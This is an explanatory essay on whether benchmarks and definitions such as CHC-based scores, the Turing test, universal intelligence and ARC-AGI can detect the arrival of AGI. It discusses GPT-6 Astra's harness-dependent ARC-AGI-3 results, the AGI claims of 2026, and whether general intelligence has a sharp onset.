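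Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) examined ability tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. People solve about 81% of the picture version, but a small group solved only 43 to 44% of a version made of symbols. The ten models tended to do better with symbols than with pictures. In another test, players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. People found it hard to remember their earlier moves. The models had a full record of the moves in their input, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. The human groups had only nine and eleven members, so the figures are rough. Still, a person and a model could get the same total on such tests for nearly opposite reasons.

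### The general factor in language models

If human intelligence tests don't transfer to language models, researchers can still look for correlations among the models' own scores. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models whose results were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on the 12 tests, which covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. One factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, more than *g* accounts for in people.

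Part of the difference has ordinary explanations. Many of the tests contained hundreds of questions, which reduces the influence of chance, and models don't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All the tests also used text, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired through training on similar material.

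Newer studies have found factors of similar strength. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Of the 39 models Krakauer collected, only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation among those 19.

Such figures could arise without any shared ability. If we tested the vocabulary and arithmetic of children aged five to fifteen and also measured their feet, all three measurements would correlate, because older children know more words, calculate better and have bigger feet. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, with foot size among its indicators. For language models, the equivalent of age may be release date. Newer models are usually larger, and their developers have improved them on many tests at once. Models also learn from overlapping collections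 of text, so adding better textbooks to the training data could raise scores in law, medicine and history together.

When Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date could predict, the share of the general factor fell from 90% to 77%, so the date explains only part of the factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of weights, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the differences. They had data on training text for too few models to examine its influence. Their last filter for duplicates also compared names and sizes, so two closely related models with different names could both have stayed in the sample. The factor is probably more than a by-product of size and date, but nobody has separated it from the effects of shared training data.

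Krakauer also calculated the factor separately for two periods. It accounted for 92% of the variation for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for models from the following six months, while average performance rose from 59% to 80%. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to build models for step-by-step reasoning or for using tools. Each period included only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a metric that treats a stronger general factor as a sign of approaching AGI would have indicated that AGI was getting further away while the models improved.

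The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model one value for capability and each benchmark one value for difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available results together. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests, and it keeps working after old benchmarks are saturated. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No known value of the index marks AGI or any other threshold in the way that 100 °C marks the boiling point of water, and fitting more benchmarks wouldn't supply a mark for AGI.

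### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does set a threshold. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory. The definition takes ten broad abilities from that theory and weights each at 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

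| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the forces on a moving object | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list of words | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
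| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the odd one out among pictures | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep to a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain consists of smaller abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten: two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 scored seven, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation.

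Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Users can compensate by pasting old notes into a model's input, but the researchers regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness. The workaround becomes expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

The profile is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but less exact than the percentages make it look. The definition describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Different graders may therefore arrive at different totals. The version of a test can also affect the score. The example task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to infer a sorting rule that changes without warning. GPT-5 received no points for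 adaptation. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their own version of the card test to ten models, including GPT-5, and models reached the human range on it more often than on any other test in the study.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for models newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website where they present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The ten domains may also not be the right ones for machines. CHC theory comes from correlations among people's test scores. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC abilities beneath a general factor to their 591 models, the calculation gave impossible negative variances, so they settled for a general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading. This doesn't refute the ten domains, because their tests were not ideal for the purpose and knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too. But for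 now, the list has better support as an inventory of human abilities than as a description of how machine abilities divide. Olawale Salaudeen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology co-wrote both this definition and the paper in which Sühr and colleagues ask researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues equate a score of 100% with a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested dimension. That is more than a college degree implies, and many well-educated adults would fall short. A deaf professor could lose nearly all ten points for auditory processing, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

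### How the average decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.9 + 0)/10 = 0.81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. If the pass mark is 0.8, the system counts as generally intelligent under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for missing abilities. He replaces it with the generalised mean:

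*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is a domain score, and *p* determines how far a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and the lowest score alone at extremely negative values. Scores of 90 and 40 have an arithmetic mean of 65, a geometric mean of 60 and a harmonic mean of about 55. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, so that nobody has to pick a single *p*. GPT-4 scores 7% on his measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

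There is a good case that a machine unable to remember anything new shouldn't earn a high mark for generality because it is excellent at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores that make up the total alongside it. They also say that other ways of weighting the scores could be reasonable.

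But Fourati's measure also depends on his choices. The harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, which is impossible when a score is zero, so he replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. A hundredth would be just as defensible a value for the smallest ability that a test can detect, and it would give a geometric mean of 39%. The range of *p* also matters. The following table shows the results of applying different rules to GPT-5's domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights in the first row, and asterisks mark Fourati's results. He starts from a total of 58%, one point more than the current figure, but this makes little difference.

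| Rule | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 74% |
| 40% for long-term memory storage | 38% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one millionth* | 16% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one hundredth | 39% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1* | 24% |
| Average over *p* from 0 to 1 | 46% |
| Lowest domain | 0% |

GPT-5 gives the same answers in every row. In the rows with altered weights, the other domains share the remaining weight equally.

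How an evaluator groups abilities into domains can affect the score as much as the choice of average. In the example with nine scores of 0.9, suppose the zero is for storing memories, and the evaluator merges storage and retrieval into a single memory domain with a score of 0.45. The geometric mean then rises from 0 to 0.83. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of its component abilities, mostly because GPT-5 did not earn the point for adaptation.

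Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, since it is easy to find a benchmark score near any given percentage. In his table of 17 benchmarks, the closely related GPT-5.1 scores 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. His measure gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67% on those 17 benchmarks, but none of them directly tests long-term memory. Fourati accepts that such a total covers only the abilities included.

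If the threshold for AGI is exactly 100%, the type of average doesn't matter, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. Whether a system qualifies then depends on the tasks, and one that lost a single point for failing to keep to a beat would not count as an AGI. Anyone who prefers a lower threshold, such as 90%, has to choose the weights and the type of average first, and can often decide whether a system qualifies by choosing them.

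### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 focuses on a system's profile of abilities across ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Under the proposed protocol, evaluators first test the AI system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers haven't seen. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and locate the system's results within the range of human results. A system might outperform 99% of adults at reasoning but only 10% at learning. Google DeepMind also opened a public competition to create tests for faculties that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

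Comparing a machine with a real sample of people is better than comparing it with an imagined well-educated adult. But a percentile is meaningful only if the task measures the same ability in the machine as in the people, a condition called measurement invariance. On Raven's matrices, for example, a model could rank far higher when the puzzles are presented as symbols rather than pictures.

A profile of ten percentiles also needs a rule for passing before it can serve as a detector. One possible rule requires a score at least as good as the median adult's in every faculty. If each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, as mental tests roughly do, and the scores follow bell curves, only one adult in eleven would pass, so the rule would have a sensitivity of about 9% for general intelligence in people. A rule based on the average of the ten faculties would pass about half of all adults, but it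 would also pass a machine that can't learn anything new if the machine did well enough at everything else.

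## Definitions and tests made for machines

Unlike psychologists, computer scientists have mostly designed tests and definitions specifically for machines. The oldest well-known example dates from 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to decide whether a machine could count as intelligent.

### The Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing argued that we would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. He considered the test very general because the interrogator may ask about almost anything.

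Programs failed the test for decades. Jones and Bergen ran an easier version in which each participant talked to a single partner for five minutes (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024). Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. A year later, Jones and Bergen ran the three-party game, in which the interrogator can compare the two witnesses directly. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025).

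| Machine witness | Share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions for the model to behave like a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. The software also delayed each message by about as long as a person would need to type it.

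GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's rule, with interrogators mistaking it for the human 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, they could still tell it apart from people, because they had a consistent but mistaken idea of what a person sounds like, and reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen concluded that the game tests how humanlike a system seems, not intelligence directly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they were based on a witness not knowing something, so a machine could lose by knowing too much. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the persona instructions, but its win rate doubled when it had them. Jones and Bergen reply that models are flexible partly because instructions can change their behaviour so easily. They add that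 simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it supports a claim about imitation rather than intelligence.

The test also falls short of the standards for a detector. ELIZA matches patterns in a message and returns a stock reply, yet interrogators chose it over a real person in 23% of its games, sometimes because they didn't expect an AI to be rude. Interrogators correctly identified the person in only 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 prompted to adopt a persona, even though people are the one undisputed case of general intelligence.

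In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposes a test that, like Turing's, lets the judge ask anything, but doesn't require the machine to pretend to be human. The judge designs several days of work at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Its developers wouldn't know the task in advance, so they couldn't tune the system to it. But success at one job is weak evidence of ability at others, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a machine would have to master, so a lenient judge and a demanding one could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

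### A formula for intelligence in general

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that could apply equally to a person, a dog, a robot and a chess program. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
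- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
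- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor in favouring the simple ones. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 next. An intelligent person prefers the simpler rule, and agents that do the same score higher under these weights. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low universal intelligence, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

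To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, each a box with two buttons that an agent presses 100 times. The first box gives a reward of 0.01 for every press of the left button. The second gives 0.01 for every press that differs from the previous one. The third gives 0.01 for every press that fits the repeating pattern left, left, right, right. Agent A always presses left. Agent B learns by trial and error, and gets no reward on 30 presses in each box while it looks for the rule. The program lengths are invented and much too short to be realistic.

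| Box | Agent A | Agent B | Program length, first language | Program length, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A change pays | 0.00 | 0.70 | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| The pattern pays | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3 bits | 6 bits |

In the first programming language, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.56, and agent B scores 0.7 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.61. The second language needs three more bits for any rule that depends on more than the current press, so the weights become 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. Agent A now scores 0.51 and agent B scores 0.38. Changing only the language has ranked agent A, which can't learn anything, as more intelligent than agent B.

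The reference machine is the computer or language that runs the programs. Switching to a different one changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. A hundred bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long file, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so three bits can change a weight by a factor of eight, as in the example, and a hundred bits can change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

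In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left. A new reference machine can give 99% of the total weight to an environment where pressing left first brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that presses right and never does anything useful again scores at least 0.99. By a similar construction, any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

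Counting only natural machines would exclude such contrived ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a short translation program to some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard. Others object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

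Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every input. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all possible strings of digits, compute *K* for each, and print the first string with a *K* above one million. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. One can find a short program for an environment but can't in general prove that no shorter one exists, because some shorter candidates keep running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop.

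Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided computing *K* by generating environments at random. Each environment was a program made of randomly chosen symbols from a language with only a handful of them. A particular short program is more likely to come up than a particular long one, so the sampling itself gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The agent interacted with each program for a fixed number of rounds, and its score was its average reward. Legg and Veness discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 steps of computation in one round. They also ran every program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

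This produced usable and sensible scores for several learning programs, an achievement for a definition that nobody can evaluate exactly. But Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, so they couldn't determine how much the ranking depended on it. They also didn't set a score at which general intelligence begins. Human performance wouldn't necessarily provide one, since Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms. The human brain is specialised for input from the human senses, which is very different from a stream of abstract symbols from a random program.

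### Intelligence as efficient learning

Universal intelligence depends only on rewards. Legg and Hutter say that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, and an enormous table that listed AIXI's first moves for every situation would score almost as well as AIXI. François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed a definition in 2019 that treats such a table very differently. For Chollet, skill at a task can come from built-in knowledge or from huge amounts of practice, and intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

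intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

If one program needs 20 games to reach a certain level in an unfamiliar card game and another needs 20 million, they end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. The table of moves has almost nothing left to learn, so its skill counts very little toward its intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

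A test based on this definition must use problems that are new to the test-taker and limit how much prior knowledge helps. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with red, turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on notions that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and need no language or specialist facts.

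ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, in March 2025. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, and members of the public averaged 60%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 3% in April, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post that relays ARC Prize's results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a competition with 1,455 teams reached 24% by November, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models have since passed 24%, and the best now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1.

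The third version, announced in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players receive no instructions and have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, because each action adds to the player's experience, which is one of the quantities in the denominator of Chollet's formula. For the human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

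People can solve all of the games, but a typical person may not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level.

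ARC Prize analysed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the games in May 2026. The model scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with two results, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Two scores for the same model

Astra's results differ mainly because of the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. A game can take hundreds of actions, and the harness determines what the model can still consult when it chooses the next one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory functions OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long,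 so that the model can continue from earlier work.

OpenAI had already found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on how the harness handled the model's earlier reasoning and history. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, the score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

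The two headline figures for Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing them at the same setting makes little difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

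The technology site TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra, with OpenAI's memory functions and no extra reasoning, beat its own best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other.

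The right figure depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI answers that customers use its models with the memory functions switched on. A test of human players would also normally let them remember their thoughts between moves. But a system that depends on its maker's software to remember a game has a weakness that could matter in longer tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat a similar dependence as a gap in memory. The benchmark can't establish whether the candidate for general intelligence is the model alone or the model with its software. The same question would arise with any detector, including one that reads a model's activations.

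In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also developed its own compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves.

This is strong evidence of fast learning within a game. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because counting actions captures only the experience a system gains during the test. Astra had already learned from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula would include that in the denominator. Human players also bring years of experience from childhood, education and video games, but nobody has a good way to put that on the same scale as a training run, so ARC-AGI-3 measures only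 the part of the definition that is practical to measure.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as saturated, with Astra scoring 99.9%. It also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". Brockman spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

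ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and agreed that Astra surpassed its human baseline for efficiency, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI system can improve itself.

The AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For Turing's game, it could cite results only from earlier GPT models. In another proposed test, the coffee test, which goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid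 to do. The AGI Society concludes that Astra has not been tested on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Astra's results on newer benchmarks are uneven. According to OpenAI, it scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A near-perfect score on one difficult test therefore doesn't reliably predict the score on another. Low scores like these don't show that a system is less capable than people, since a typical adult would probably do worse on many of the tasks.

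The AGI Society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it, so the proof, even if correct, doesn't show what Astra can do alone.

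Marcus objected to Huang's declaration partly on procedural grounds, and he was right about the procedure. His reply also referred to a standard of his own, the ten tasks that he and Brundage had drawn up. Huang could have disputed the list or shown that Astra met it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, which means tailoring the instructions carefully to the test. This criticism applies somewhat to the 99.9% score, though the difference there came from memory management rather than wording. It applies much less to the 62.7% score, which Astra reached in a minimal setup shared with its competitors.

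### Moving goalposts or narrow tests

Supporters of the AGI claims can argue that critics keep raising the standard and that no result would ever satisfy them. For decades the Turing test was the best-known standard for machine intelligence, but when a machine passed it in 2025, researchers discussed what the test measured. ARC Prize followed ARC-AGI-1 with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and is planning the next generation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a test can never detect AGI if its threshold rises after every result.

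The other reading is that each test turned out to measure something narrower than its designers intended. People once regarded skill at chess as a mark of intelligence, for example, but Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that our concept of intelligence will keep changing with technology. Someone who revises a standard because the test proved too narrow has learned something about the test, although the revision can look like an excuse to others.

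One way to tell the readings apart is by when the doubts first appeared. Philosophers and computer scientists objected long before 2025 that human judges are easy to fool, and one such objection to Turing's game dates from 1964. ARC Prize stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on it, made the same point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, months before Astra was released. These critics did not change their position after machines did well on the tests. Still, the name ARC-AGI suggests more than the foundation's caveats support, so anyone who took high scores for a sign of AGI had some excuse.

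If a test measures general intelligence, passing it should predict success elsewhere, which can also be checked. ELIZA won 23% of its games and can do almost nothing else. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but the model scored 7.8% on games that most people can learn to play. The harness explains part of that low score, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the published games when it kept its memory. On the whole, this evidence favours the second reading.

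A low score on a benchmark of this kind is also weaker evidence that AGI has not arrived than ARC Prize's approach suggests. Under that approach, AGI has not arrived as long as people find the tasks easy and machines don't. But a change of software nearly tripled Sol's score without changing its weights, so a low score can reflect the test conditions. And if OpenAI's estimate is right, the average human tester would score below 50%. A rule that counted any score below saturation as evidence against general intelligence would therefore count against most of the people who played.

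*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of a vague everyday word is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. People once called whales fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because it was more useful, and nobody accuses them of moving the goalposts. A revised definition of intelligence could be justified in the same way if it explained or predicted more than the old one. Carnap's view is harder to reconcile with a detector, which needs a fixed criterion for "present" before anyone takes a measurement.

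People can also lower the standard for AGI. Ng complains that businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise by using a much lower standard than the public has in mind.

The list by Marcus and Brundage and the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both have pass marks, so neither side has to rely on the other's good faith. If a system meets either standard and the people who set that standard then ask for more, critics can fairly accuse them of moving the goalposts.

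## Whether general intelligence has an onset

A metric can detect AGI's arrival only if there is an onset to detect. This could be a moment in training when a model becomes generally intelligent, or a threshold size above which models are generally intelligent. Since at least 2022, researchers have studied how language models gain abilities. Their results are better evidence than Brockman's impression that no such moment occurred, though nearly all of them concern one ability at a time.

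### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They compared models of different sizes within several families, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and measured size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in training. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training and then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Other abilities followed the same pattern at other sizes:

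| Ability | Model family | Training operations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

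Wei and colleagues compare these changes to phase transitions, which are rapid qualitative changes like the freezing of water. They argue that nobody could have predicted the changes by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at the last ability in the table, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. PaLM later succeeded without a major change of design, mostly because it was bigger.

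If general intelligence arrived in the same way, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and get AGI without any sign of it in the previous model. A detector that gave warning of such a sharp onset would be very valuable.

### The argument that generality is all or nothing

Some people expect a sharp onset for a theoretical reason. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues, "A system is either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between." It compares generality to Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, with enough memory and time, it can run any program that any computer can run. For example, a programming language in which the number of repetitions of every loop must be fixed before the loop starts can add, multiply and sort, but some calculations are impossible in it, however powerful the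 computer. Allowing loops that continue until some condition is met makes the language Turing-complete.

The essay argues that human thought has this kind of universality. People can model any mathematical object, and they can bundle complicated things into simpler ones, treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. Limited memory slows people down, but pen and paper help, and the essay regards such limits as differences of quantity. It adds that any agent in a world larger than its own mind must be able to do the same, because it has to rely on simplified models and can't know in advance what rules the next level of description will follow. Chemistry, for example, works differently from geopolitics. On this view there is only one way to be generally capable, and a system that falls just short of it is far more limited.

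The essay also predicts that the internal change would come slightly before the visible one. When the core of general intelligence first forms, it may have little computing power, and older habits may override it most of the time. The essay suggests running tools that can recognise this core throughout training and stopping as soon as they find it. This account includes nearly everything in the strong claim: a definite property, an onset, an internal trace and some lead time. But the essay acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet, and that the gap between the two changes might last only a few training steps.

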